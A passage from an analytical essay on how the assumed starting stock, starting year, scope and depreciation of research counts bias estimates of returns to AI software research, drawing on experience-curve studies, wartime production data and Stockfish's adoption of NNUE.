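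That makes the R&D conventions risky to use here. A growth rate of 3% may suit an established industry, but in the example without depreciation it gives a starting stock of 3,333, more than six times the figure at 20% growth. Adding 15% depreciation lowers it to 556, which looks more reasonable, but that rate comes from studies of firms. A firm's research can lose its value to the firm simply because competitors learn the same things, as Griliches points out, but the field as a whole loses nothing when that happens.

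## How far can a wrong starting value move the estimated returns?

In the example field, where research grows at 20% a year, setting the starting stock at half its true size lowers the r estimated from five years of data by about a third. Setting it at twice its true size raises the estimate by about 60%. With twenty years of data, the errors fall to about 15% and 20% respectively, and they continue to shrink slowly after that.

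### The formula for the error

Suppose the Jones law holds with λ = 1 and research doesn't lose value with age. Let S0 be the true starting stock, S0′ the one a forecaster assumes, and C the research done since the first date. The true stock has grown from S0 to S0 + C, so efficiency has risen by a factor of ((S0 + C)/S0)^r. The forecaster measures this rise correctly but compares it with the wrong growth in the stock, from S0′ to S0′ + C. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

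estimated r / true r = ln((S0 + C)/S0) / ln((S0′ + C)/S0′)

The right side doesn't contain r, so a given mistake changes the estimate by the same percentage whether the true r is 0.5 or 3. If the assumed start is too small, the stock seems to have doubled more times than it did and the estimate is too low, while a start that is too large makes the estimate too high.

In a very short series, C is small compared with either starting stock. The logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small, so the two logarithms are close to C/S0 and C/S0′, and their ratio is close to S0′/S0. The estimate of r is then proportional to the assumed starting stock, so doubling that stock doubles the estimate. The error is largest in this case. As research accumulates, the ratio moves from S0′/S0 towards 1 without passing it.

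If the true stock doubles n times over a long series, a stock that starts at twice its true value doubles only about n − 1 times, so the estimated returns are too high by a factor of n/(n − 1). The error falls to 10% once the true stock has doubled 11 times, which takes 38 years at 20% growth.

The table applies the formula to the example field, with a true starting stock of 500 and a true r of 1. The second column gives the past growth rate a forecaster would have to assume to get each starting stock from the steady-state formula. All the figures are calculated rather than measured.

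| Assumed starting stock | Past growth it implies | r from 5 years | r from 10 years | r from 20 years | r from 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, compared from the end of year 1 | – | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 500 (true) | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2.80 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
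| 3,333 | 3% | 4.36 | 2.98 | 1.82 | 1.31 |

In the first row, cumulative research counted from zero rises from 111 researcher-years at the end of year 1 to 859 at the end of year 5, which is 2.96 doublings. Efficiency doubles 1.15 times over those four years, so the estimated returns are 1.15/2.96, or 0.39.

Overestimating the starting stock distorts the estimate of r more than underestimating it by the same proportion. Over five years, a starting stock five times too small divides the estimate by 2.3, while one five times too large multiplies it by 3.4. The 3% growth rate that some economists assume for established industries would give an estimated r above 4 in a field where the true value is 1.

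The error depends on how much the stock has grown, and the number of years is only a rough guide to that. A field whose research grows at 60% a year has as many doublings in five years as the example field has in fifteen. If its starting stock is twice too large, its five-year estimate is 27% too high, compared with 61% for the example field over the same period.

### Which side of the threshold?

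A forecaster who only wants to know whether r is above 1 can turn the problem round. The estimate exceeds 1 if efficiency has grown by a larger factor than the assumed stock. If efficiency has grown by a factor F, this happens when

S0′ > C/(F − 1)

The forecaster doesn't have to guess anything on the right side. It is a break-even value, so they only have to judge whether the field had done more or less research than that before the data began.

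Suppose the true r in the example field were 0.7. Efficiency would roughly double over five years, and the break-even value would be 847 researcher-years. A forecaster who assumed past growth of 10% would start the stock at 1,000 and estimate an r of 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1 even though the true value is below it. If the true r were 1.3, efficiency would rise 3.7-fold and the break-even value would be 322. A forecaster who started the stock at 250 would then estimate an r of 0.87, wrongly placing it below the threshold.

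The break-even value falls quickly as F rises. In OpenAI's image-recognition series, training efficiency rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so the estimate exceeds 1 if the starting stock is more than 1/43 (about 2.3%) of the research done in those seven years. All computer vision research before 2012 probably adds up to more than that, but a count limited to people who trained large neural networks on images might come out lower. The result applies to the efficiency of training models, not of running them.

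### Why a wrong start bends the curve

With the right starting stock, a plot of the logarithm of efficiency against the logarithm of the stock is a straight line with slope r. A wrong start bends it. One more researcher-year raises the true stock by a share 1/(S0 + C) and the assumed stock by a share 1/(S0′ + C), so the slope at any moment is

r × (S0′ + C)/(S0 + C)

If the example stock starts at 250, the slope is 0.5 at first, 0.82 after five years and 0.99 after twenty, and the curve bends upwards. If it starts at 1,000, the slope is 2 at first, 1.37 after five years and 1.02 after twenty, and the curve flattens.

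A forecaster can use this to test and adjust the starting stock, raising it if the curve bends upwards and lowering it if the curve flattens, until the line is straight. The error also shrinks faster in the slope over later years than in the overall estimate. When the stock starts at 1,000, twenty years of data give an r of 1.20, but the last five years alone give 1.03. A forecaster with a long record can therefore build the stock from all of it and estimate r from the later part, though this means discarding the earlier observations from the estimate.

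In a short series the bend is almost invisible. The best straight line through the example's starting point and its five year-end values has a slope of 0.67 if the stock starts at 250 and 1.61 if it starts at 1,000. The line misses efficiency by at most 3.3% in any year in the first case and 2.7% in the second, and both fits explain more than 99% of the variation. Larger starting values are hardly any easier to reject, because the best line never misses by more than about 7%, even as the assumed start and the estimated r grow without limit. If efficiency is uncertain by 10% from year to year, the shape of the curve sets practically no upper limit on the starting stock or on r.

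Real series are less smooth than that. Erdil and colleagues describe a steady upward drift in Stockfish's efficiency, with small fluctuations and a large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A jump late in a series bends the end of the curve upward, and a starting stock that is too small has the same effect. If a forecaster raised the starting stock to straighten the line, they would be treating one invention as evidence about research done before 2013.

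The bend may also be real. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* explains falling production costs by random search within a fixed set of technological possibilities. In that theory, improvement can start more slowly than the later power law would predict, and can eventually stop. The slow start would look like a starting stock that is too small, and the end of progress would look like one that is too large. The test works only if r is constant.

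A lucky discovery that permanently raises efficiency also causes trouble, because it puts every later point above the old line, and a few such shocks in a row look like a curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested for lasting shocks in cost data on 51 products. For about half of the products, fitting a straight line to the levels of cost and cumulative production left errors so persistent that the apparent relationship could have been spurious. They compared yearly changes instead.

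### How regression weights the years

An endpoint comparison uses only the total change in efficiency and the total change in the stock. A regression uses every year, but it doesn't treat the years equally. Let X be the change in the logarithm of the stock in a given year and Y the change in the logarithm of efficiency, so that Y/X is that year's own estimate of r. The endpoint comparison, ΣY/ΣX, is an average of these yearly estimates in which each year counts in proportion to X. The formula that Lafond and colleagues use for yearly changes is

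estimated r = ΣXY / ΣX²

This is also an average of the yearly estimates, but each year is weighted by X², so years in which the stock grew fast count more. The more common regression fits a straight line through the levels, which gives the most weight to changes in the middle of the series and the least to those at either end.

With twenty years of noiseless data from the example field, where the true r is 1, the three methods give:

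| Assumed starting stock | Endpoints | Regression on yearly changes | Regression on levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The slopes are most misleading in the early years. When the starting value is too small, the assumed stock grows fastest in those years, so weighting years by stock growth makes the estimate worse. When the starting value is too large, the assumed stock grows slowest then, and the same weighting helps a little. The regression on levels does better than the endpoints in both cases because it gives less weight to the first few years.

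Over five years, the three methods' estimates differ by less than 0.02 with either wrong starting value. The choice of method matters more for a stock started at zero, because its first recorded changes are so large. Between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, the estimate for that stock is 0.39 using the endpoints and 0.35 using the regression on yearly changes.

Regression still has an advantage when the data are noisy, since an endpoint comparison depends on only two measurements of efficiency. If the last measurement is 10% too high, a five-year comparison with the correct starting stock gives estimated returns of 1.10 instead of 1. But none of the three methods corrects the starting value, and a narrow margin of error around the fitted slope doesn't account for uncertainty about that value.

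### The same problem in experience curves

Experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production, date back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses the name "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that such a curve follows a power law. The exponent in Wright's law corresponds to r. It is the number of times cost halves for each doubling of cumulative production. Production records seldom go back to the first unit, so these studies also need a starting value.

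*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) set the starting value to zero. It used 10 to 39 years of data on costs and yearly output for each of 62 technologies, and added up production from the first year on record. For each past date, it fitted six formulas to the earlier data and used them to forecast later costs. Wright's law forecast best, but a formula in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year did almost as well.

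The engineer Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = Ae^(gt), while cost falls exponentially, as y = Be^(−mt). Solving the first equation for time and putting the result into the second gives

y = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. Two exponential trends therefore always produce a power law. Nagy and colleagues compared each technology's fitted exponent with m/g and found that the two nearly coincided.

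That agreement doesn't show whether the starting value is right, because a different start changes the growth of the cumulative total and the fitted exponent together. If the example stock starts at 1,000, it seems to grow by 12.4% a year over the first five years, while efficiency grows by 20%. The ratio of efficiency growth to stock growth is then 1.61, the same as the slope of the fitted line, even though the true r is still 1.

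Good forecasts are only slightly better evidence that the starting value is right. A forecaster who fitted five years of the example with a starting value of 250, and knew how much research the next five would bring, would predict a 2.14-fold rise in efficiency. The actual rise would be 2.72-fold, so the forecast would be 21% too low. The error model that Nagy and colleagues fitted to their own forecasts implies a typical error of roughly 20% to 30% five years ahead, so a shortfall of this size wouldn't stand out.

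Irregular production would help separate the explanations, because Wright's law predicts that costs fall faster when output speeds up, while the time trend predicts that they keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues write that their database doesn't contain enough such cases. Even when yearly output is irregular, cumulative output is smoother. Lafond and colleagues derive that, in the long run, the variance of growth in the cumulative total is the variance of growth in yearly output multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate. At 20% growth this factor is about 0.1, so the standard deviation of growth in the total is about a third of that in yearly output. A research stock smooths research flow in the same way.

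### What a starting correction does to real estimates

Lafond and colleagues used much of the same data but estimated a starting value instead of assuming zero. They took the steady-state formula from studies of R&D and applied it using each product's average growth rate over the available years. They had to drop electric ranges from the sample because output hadn't grown, so the formula would have divided by zero.

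The effect on the fitted exponents depends heavily on how fast production grew. In the table, the years of data, growth rates and corrected exponents come from Lafond and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated from those growth rates. The last column compares the first and last years, assuming smooth trends and counting only production since the data begin.

| Product | Years of data | Yearly growth of output | Starting value, in multiples of first-year output | Exponent with correction | Approximate exponent from zero |
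|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 78 | 0.8% | 125 | 2.59 | 0.33 |
| Cars | 21 | 2.6% | 38 | 2.83 | 0.46 |
| Beer | 17 | 13.7% | 6.8 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Solar panels | 41 | 31.5% | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Transistors | 38 | 58.5% | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

For milk and cars, the data track a measure of performance instead of cost. In all five cases the correction raises the exponent, as the formula for the error predicts. The increase is small for transistors and solar panels, but the exponent rises to about eight times its original value for milk and about six times for cars.

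The estimate for milk was sensitive to the starting value even though its 78-year record is the longest of the five. At 0.8% growth, cumulative output takes almost 90 years to double, so the record covers less than one doubling. The solar record covers about 18 doublings and the transistor record about 31. OpenAI's image-recognition series spans seven years, so it would cover only six doublings even if research had grown at 60% a year throughout.

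The corrected exponent for milk is not necessarily better. It assumes that output had always grown at 0.8% a year, and it implies that one more doubling of cumulative output would improve performance sixfold. Lafond and colleagues say that such a correction may or may not be meaningful, depending on the product, and list the method among their caveats as "largely untested". When they tried slightly different ways of building the cumulative totals, their pooled results barely changed, which they attribute to production having grown steadily. This is reassuring about forecasts for steadily growing products, but not about the exponent for any one of those products.

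The correction also makes the exponent nearly circular, because with a steady-state start and steady growth, the fitted exponent must be close to the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of output. For solar panels, the ratio is 12.1%/31.5%, or 0.38, the same as the fitted exponent. For milk, the ratio is 2.5 and the exponent is 2.59. Anyone who builds an AI research stock this way, with a growth rate taken from the same few years, will mostly recover the ratio of the growth rates.

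### Wartime production

Even a correct starting value wouldn't make the exponent a causal estimate. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that statistics alone can't separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, and that the estimated effect of learning is generally too high. Suppose costs fall by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, cumulative production grows by 10% a year, and the true exponent is 0.2. Costs then fall by 5% a year, and the experience curve gives an exponent of 0.5. Falling costs may also cause some of the growth in production, because lower prices can raise sales. These influences bias the exponent upward, while starting the stock at zero biases it downward, so a plausible estimate may result from errors that offset each other.

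In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs largely determined demand, so low costs had less influence on output. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and fell, which made it easier to distinguish from a steady time trend. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and then cut output sharply. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling, following a roughly straight line against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. Starting cumulative production at zero is defensible for a new model like this one.

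For most products it wasn't, and the steady-state formula didn't work either, because production hadn't grown exponentially. The three researchers used historical records instead. American factories had built 62,401 aircraft before the war and 296,429 during it, a ratio of 0.21, so the researchers gave each type of aircraft prior experience equal to about a fifth of its own wartime output. The ratio was about 2 for trucks and about 0.01 for tanks. Some categories needed rougher guesses. For example, the ratios for individual weapons ranged from 0.08 for machine guns to 0.62 for pistols and revolvers, and the researchers used 0.4 for all guns and small arms.

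They left only the records of labour per unit from individual plants and products uncorrected. Their rule bases a plant's prior experience on its wartime output, so it would have assigned the least prior experience to plants that opened late, which actually had the most. In these uncorrected data, cumulative production grew by an average of 20.1% a month, while monthly production grew by 4.4%. In the corrected data on War Department contracts, cumulative production grew by 3.5% and monthly production by 3.0%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the missing correction.

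To test their guesses, they multiplied the starting values for the contract data by factors from 0 to 5 and estimated the effects again. The results changed noticeably, often giving the time trend a larger role. In the main estimate for these contracts, the time trend accounted for about 54% of the fall in prices. Across all their data, they found that its share could exceed about 70% only with implausible starting values, and that experience still lowered costs under a very wide range of starting values. The direction of the effect was therefore much more certain than its size. This supports their conclusion that extra demand can bring costs down, but the threshold for AI software depends on the size of the effect.

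## In which year should the count of research begin?

The count should begin early enough to include the research that produced the first efficiency level in the data. For AI software, it is unclear how early that is, and the choice of year can change the estimated returns by a factor of two.

The starting year can be the year the yearly figures begin, which determines how much earlier research the forecaster has to guess. It can also be a cutoff before which the forecaster believes research no longer matters. These two years can differ. A forecaster whose data begin in 2014 can still count research from the 1980s by including it in the starting stock. Even if the data go back to 1956, the forecaster can choose to ignore everything before 2012. Starting the stock at zero in the first year of a dataset treats earlier research as irrelevant merely because the dataset leaves it out.

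The first year of a dataset is often arbitrary. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* covered 2015 to 2023 in its 2025 edition and covers 2016 to 2024 in its 2026 edition. A forecaster who starts from zero in the first available year would lose a year of research by switching to the newer edition.

### 1956, 2012 or 2017

The field got its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so *DeepDiveAI* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts its collection of 4.4 million AI papers in that year. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for starting in 1960, and counts 3.1 million publications up to 2021. An early start leaves little earlier research to estimate, since few people had worked on the subject before. But it also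 counts early work, much of which went into approaches that today's AI software doesn't use, such as systems of hand-written rules.

The early decades add little to a total count of publications. Hajkowicz and colleagues find that more than half of the publications appeared in the last five years of the period they studied, and that growth before then averaged 17% a year. At that rate, work more than twenty years old makes up only about 4% of the stock. Starting the count in 1956 rather than 1970 therefore makes little difference, but leaving out the decade just before the efficiency data begin can make a large difference.

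Counting authors instead of papers would shrink the early share further. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers about 500,000 AI papers, reports that the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.1 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2021. However, a few early ideas may have mattered far more than their share of the papers, and neither count would reflect that.

A forecaster could begin the count in **2012**, but the starting stock would have to be above zero. That year a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and computer vision researchers soon switched to similar methods. A forecaster could argue that most earlier work on vision then became obsolete. OpenAI's series for training efficiency also begins with AlexNet, so the research and efficiency series would start in the same year. But AlexNet relied on a type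 of network and a training method that researchers had developed by the 1980s, so its efficiency in 2012 was partly the product of that earlier work.

The latest candidate is **2017**, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Starting there makes sense if work on earlier designs has little value for language models now. But the transformer's central mechanism, attention, came from earlier translation systems, and its developers kept many older training techniques. Epoch AI's efficiency estimates for language models begin in 2012, so a 2017 start would also discard five years of data. Keeping those years while counting research only from 2017 would be inconsistent, because the efficiency gains would include the transformer but the research total would leave out the work that led to it.

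More generally, restarting the count after every breakthrough would keep the stock young, so it would grow quickly. Returns would then look low even in a field where research had been very productive.

### When research speeds up at the starting year

A breakthrough attracts researchers, so the years that look like natural starting points are often years when the growth rate of research changed. According to OECD figures reported by ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, AI publications grew by 10% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 23% a year from 2015 to 2018. A forecaster whose data begin at the change can use only the later rate in the steady-state formula.

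Suppose research flow grew by 5% a year before the starting date and by 30% a year afterwards, compounding continuously, and that old research keeps its value. The true starting stock is then 1/0.05, or 20 years of research at the starting date's pace. Estimating the stock from the later growth rate gives 1/0.30, or 3.3 years. Over the next ten years, the field adds another 63.6 years' worth. The true stock grows from 20 to 83.6, which is 2.06 doublings, while the estimated stock grows from 3.3 to 67, which is 4.33 doublings.

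The estimated r is then 2.06/4.33, or 48% of its true value. If the true r were 1.5, the forecaster would estimate 0.72 and wrongly place the field below the threshold. With five years of data the estimate would be 31% of the true value, and with twenty years it would be 70%.

Growth changed less in the data of Hajkowicz and colleagues, averaging 26% a year in the last five years, compared with 17% before. Using 26% for the whole past would make a five-year estimate of r about 20% too low. Using the rate from a single year is riskier. In *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, AI journal publications rose by 34.5% in 2020 but by an average of only 8.8% a year from 2000 to 2020. With no depreciation in the formula, the 2020 rate gives a starting stock about a quarter as large as the twenty-year average does.

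All of this assumes that the older research still counts. If it doesn't, the small stock may be the right one. Suppose that only work on a new approach improves the software, and that this work had always grown by 30% a year within a larger, slower-growing field. The correct starting stock would then be 3.3 years, and a forecaster who used 20 would mistake a true r of 0.7 for 1.47.

This argument works only if the older research is mostly useless. If half of it still counted, the true starting stock would be 10 years of initial flow, and using the small stock would make the ten-year estimate a third too low. If a quarter counted, the estimate would be only 13% too low.

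Changes in the pace of progress could help settle when the count should begin. A stock that starts at 20 grows by 5% a year at first and by 24% a year after a decade, so with a constant r, efficiency growth should rise almost fivefold. If the stock starts at 3.3, it grows by 30% a year throughout, and efficiency growth should be steady. This difference is large enough that it might be visible even in noisy data, unless the new approach also lowered r, which would hide the acceleration.

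### Narrow and broad counts

The same question of relevance arises when choosing which neighbouring areas of research to count. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts can grow much faster than broad ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives about 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average growth rate of 8.8% a year. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers only five leading conferences, the number of papers rose from about 2,445 in 2017 to nearly 19,800 in 2025, or 29.9% a year. The periods differ, but dividing the same efficiency growth by these two rates would give values of r that differ by a factor of 3.4.

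Growth differs even between individual conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly paper counts for five of them. Papers at AAAI, an old conference that covers all of AI, increased about fivefold between 2014 and 2024. Papers at ICLR, which began in 2013 and focuses on deep learning, increased about sixtyfold, from 38 to 2,260. If both counts start from zero in 2014, the AAAI stock doubled 1.5 times between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, and the ICLR stock doubled 2.6 times.

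Broad counts include much work that doesn't make AI software more efficient. Hajkowicz and colleagues find AI publications in over 98% of 333 research fields, and between 2020 and 2021 the AI share of publications rose fastest in dentistry. A dentist who applies an existing AI system usually doesn't improve it. Broad classifiers also mislabel papers. When Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on articles from computing journals, it classified as AI 63% of the articles that experts had judged not to be about AI.

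Narrow counts of publications miss research that companies do not publish. According to Stanford HAI, industry accounted for 11.5% of AI publications with a known affiliation in 2024, but for more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. If unpublished research has grown faster than published research, the true stock has grown faster than either count shows.

Ideally, researchers would choose the count that best explains changes in efficiency. Erdil and colleagues report that this often fails, because no available measure of research explains progress significantly better than a model in which research has no effect. The choice then depends on judgement about who contributed.

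### What Stockfish took from shogi

Important contributions sometimes come from outside the field. Stockfish's jump in strength in 2020 came from a neural network that took over the job of judging positions from hand-written rules. Stockfish's announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, traces the method, known as NNUE, to programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network runs quickly on ordinary processors because a typical move requires recalculating only part of it.

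In a test of 60,000 games, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the old one. That is a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. By the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use, this one change was equivalent to making the program 1.9 times as efficient.

Erdil and colleagues measure research on Stockfish by the number of tests its developers run. That count includes the work of adapting and tuning Stockfish's neural network for chess, but not the work of inventing the method behind it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* traces the method to the shogi programmer Yu Nasu in 2018, and reports that another developer brought it into Stockfish in 2019. A count of all chess research would also miss Nasu's work, because it was on shogi.

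Leaving out this outside research can make the returns to chess research look too high or too low, depending on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the counted research. Suppose the stock of chess research doubles from 100 to 200. If the outside stock rises from 10 to 100, the total goes from 110 to 300, or 1.45 doublings, so the chess-only count makes r 45% too high. If the outside stock instead rises from 100 to 110, the total goes from 200 to 310, or 0.63 doublings, and the chess-only count makes r 37% too low. Nasu's invention came during the period of the Stockfish data, which suggests an overestimate, but it also drew on much older research into neural networks.

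Adding all shogi research to the chess count wouldn't solve the problem, because some of it has no use in chess. Some chess research had also contributed to the success of the shogi programs that first used NNUE. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, those programs combined NNUE with a search method based on Stockfish's.

Economists have had this problem with other technologies. Erdil and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to study the falling price of light but couldn't construct a suitable research series. They didn't know how to capture all the work that had lowered the price, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

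### Stocks built from conference papers

The yearly figures from Coakley and colleagues allow a comparison of starting years using real data. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014, 2,667 in 2017, 4,695 in 2019 and 12,026 in 2024. The table counts each paper as one unit of research, without depreciation, and follows each stock over the same five years. The "steady past" rows use the steady-state formula with the growth rate from the starting year to 2024, while the last two rows assume slower growth before 2014.

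| Start of the count | Starting stock | End of 2019 | End of 2024 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, nothing earlier | 0 | 10,982 | 51,376 | 2.23 |
| 2014, nothing earlier | 0 | 16,406 | 56,800 | 1.79 |
| 2014, steady past at 26% | 4,664 | 21,070 | 61,464 | 1.54 |
| 2017, steady past at 24% | 11,110 | 22,092 | 62,486 | 1.50 |
| 2014, earlier growth of 10% | 12,060 | 28,466 | 68,860 | 1.27 |
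| 2014, earlier growth of 5% | 24,120 | 40,526 | 80,920 | 1.00 |

Every stock gains the same 40,394 papers during the five years. If efficiency had doubled 1.5 times in that period, the estimated r would range from 0.67 in the first row to 1.50 in the last.

Moving the start from 2014 to 2017 has a large effect when the stock begins at zero, but almost none when the formula estimates earlier research. The starting year therefore matters less here than the decision to exclude earlier work. The two "steady past" rows agree closely because papers grew at similar average rates from both starting years, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. If growth before 2014 was slower, both stocks start too low.

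The choice of first year can also matter because not every conference is held every year. IJCAI, one of the five conferences, didn't take place in 2014. If it had published as many papers that year as in 2015, the first year's total would have been 1,775, and the average growth rate to 2024 would have been 21% instead of 26%. The formula would then give a starting stock of about 8,400 instead of 4,664. The stock would have doubled 1.37 times in the five-year window instead of 1.54, which would raise the estimated r by about 12%.

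## Does old research lose its value, and does allowing for that remove the problem?

Research on AI software probably loses little of its value with age, as long as people write down what they find. The 15% yearly loss that economists usually assume is therefore hard to justify for this field. Assuming it anyway wouldn't solve the problem of the starting stock. An error in the starting stock would fade sooner, but over five years of data, an error of a given factor would change the estimated returns more than it would without the yearly loss.

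### Lost income, replaced techniques and forgetting

When economists who study firms say that research depreciates, they usually mean that it brings the firm less income. The depreciation rate is how fast the income from a firm's past research would fall if the firm stopped doing research. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D: The Depreciation Problem*, points out that this rate depends partly on the firm's competitors and on the progress of public science, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same in every firm or every year. Much of this loss doesn't apply to a whole field, because a method still works after rivals copy it.

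A technique can also go out of use because a better one replaces it. When Stockfish adopted a neural network to judge positions, earlier work on its hand-written rules became less useful. But the change made Stockfish stronger, whereas a loss of research stock should make it weaker, so replacement alone is no reason to subtract from the stock. In Kortum's search model, every idea except the best is obsolete, yet the correct stock is still the plain sum of past research.

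Old research suffers a real loss of value if conditions change and its techniques stop working as well. A method designed for one kind of chip, or for small models, may save less computation on newer chips or in larger models. Researchers must then do new work just to keep the efficiency they had. This could happen in AI, where hardware and model sizes change quickly. It would barely affect a series such as OpenAI's, which fixes the task and the level of performance, because a program that reached that level in 2012 needs no more computation to reach it today.

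Knowledge can also disappear when the people who have it leave, and there is evidence of this from factories. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the labour Lockheed used to build each of its 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Labour per plane fell to about a sixth of its initial level by the 112th plane, in the fifth year of production, and then rose again. An ordinary experience curve can't explain the rise, because cumulative production never falls.

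Benkard considers several explanations. A strike in late 1977 had little effect on the schedule because production was already very low. If Lockheed had kept idle workers, labour per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output was high again. Benkard finds support for two other causes. Lockheed introduced a substantially different model in 1978, and experience with earlier models carried over only partly. The company also lost experience when it laid off workers and later had to train others. Seniority rules made this worse because one vacancy could set off a chain of moves affecting as many as ten jobs. Benkard also cites a 1990 study by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who found support for forgetting in shipbuilding during the Second World War.

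Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which made forgetting easier to detect. Benkard notes that if production is smooth, the same data could fit either a 20% fall in labour per doubling of experience with no forgetting, or a 25% fall with 5% forgetting. The corresponding exponents are 0.32 and 0.42 halvings of labour per doubling of experience. Allowing for forgetting therefore raises the estimated effect of experience, and smooth data can't show whether the higher estimate is right.

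Aircraft assembly is a poor guide to how quickly AI research is forgotten. Lockheed's knowledge was mainly in its workers' skills, whereas much AI research ends up in papers and code that remain when the researchers leave. Some forgetting is plausible, because companies keep methods secret and a team that breaks up may never have written down everything it knew. But researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, so a loss of 15% a year across the field seems unlikely.

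### How fast does business research lose its value?

Many depreciation rates estimated from business data are above 15%. Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, used US government data from 1987 to 2007 and a model of the profits firms expect from research. Their rates for major American high-tech industries vary but are generally higher than 15%. Bernstein and Mamuneas (2005), in *Depreciation Estimation, R&D Capital Stock, and North American Manufacturing Productivity Growth*, estimated rates of 25% for US manufacturing and 24% for Canadian manufacturing.

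Other researchers have used patent renewals to estimate how fast research loses value, reasoning that owners stop paying fees once a patent is no longer worth the cost. Hall and colleagues report one estimate of 10% to 15% and another of 25%. They warn that this method covers only patentable knowledge, and that knowledge may stay useful after the owner gives up the patent.

*Measuring Depreciation of Intangibles* (2024) used the decline in online searches for old software titles to measure how quickly people lose interest in them. It estimated a loss of 13.4% to 19.4% a year, while statistical agencies use 20% to 25%. But an old program can lose its users while its successor keeps the same algorithms, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly the techniques inside the software lose value.

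The choice of method can also change the answer. Hall estimated depreciation in two ways for American manufacturing firms between 1974 and 2003, both of which assumed that firms had chosen their research spending optimally. The estimates based on firms' sales were close to zero or negative, and a negative rate would mean that research gained value with age. The estimates based on stock-market values ranged from 20% to 40%.

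Depreciation is hard to estimate partly because a faster rate has opposite effects on the cost of a firm's research capital. Each unit costs more to maintain, but the firm has fewer units. These effects roughly cancel when research spending grows at the rate of return that investors require, as it did in much of Hall's data. The sales figures then contain almost no information about depreciation. Sales and share prices also reflect competition, so even a precise estimate from either would not isolate the loss of technical knowledge.

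Smooth spending also helps explain why different depreciation rates gave similar results in the tests by Hall and Mairesse and others. In Hall's data, the variance of research growth within firms was only about 4% of the variance in its level. When spending varies this little, stocks built with different rates are hard to tell apart.

### What a depreciating stock implies for progress

The Jones law has no depreciation, because research can only raise efficiency and nothing lowers it. With λ = 1, the law makes A^β proportional to the research stock. If that stock loses a share δ each year, A^β loses the same share, and efficiency itself loses δ/β. The law becomes

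(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I − δ/β

Depreciation limits how far efficiency can rise when research effort stays constant. If research in the example field (r = 1) stays at 100 researcher-years per year from the first date, the stock without depreciation rises from 500 to 1,500 in ten years, and efficiency triples. Progress slows after that but never ends. With 15% depreciation, the stock starts at 286 and can never exceed I/δ, or 667, because at that level the yearly loss equals the new research. Efficiency can therefore rise only 2.3-fold.

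With a high depreciation rate, efficiency would halve in less than five years if all the researchers left. It is hard to see why existing AI software would need twice as much computation merely because people had stopped studying it. This is a strong reason to reject a high rate for a field that keeps its code.

Depreciation leaves the threshold for self-accelerating progress at r = 1. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the stock gains cA a year and loses δS. With r above 1, the gain grows faster than the loss, so progress accelerates as long as the stock is growing when AI takes over the research. With r below 1, the loss eventually catches up with the gain and progress stops, instead of continuing ever more slowly as it would without depreciation. In Eth and Davidson's timings, the first doubling takes a month, so a loss of 15% a year would hardly affect the early doublings.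 Depreciation affects a forecast more by changing the value of r estimated from past data.

### When the depreciation rate changes the estimate

If research has always grown at a constant rate g, the stock is I/(g + δ). Raising δ from zero to 15% makes the stock in the example 43% smaller at every date, but the stock still grows by 20% a year. The value of δ therefore has no effect on r.

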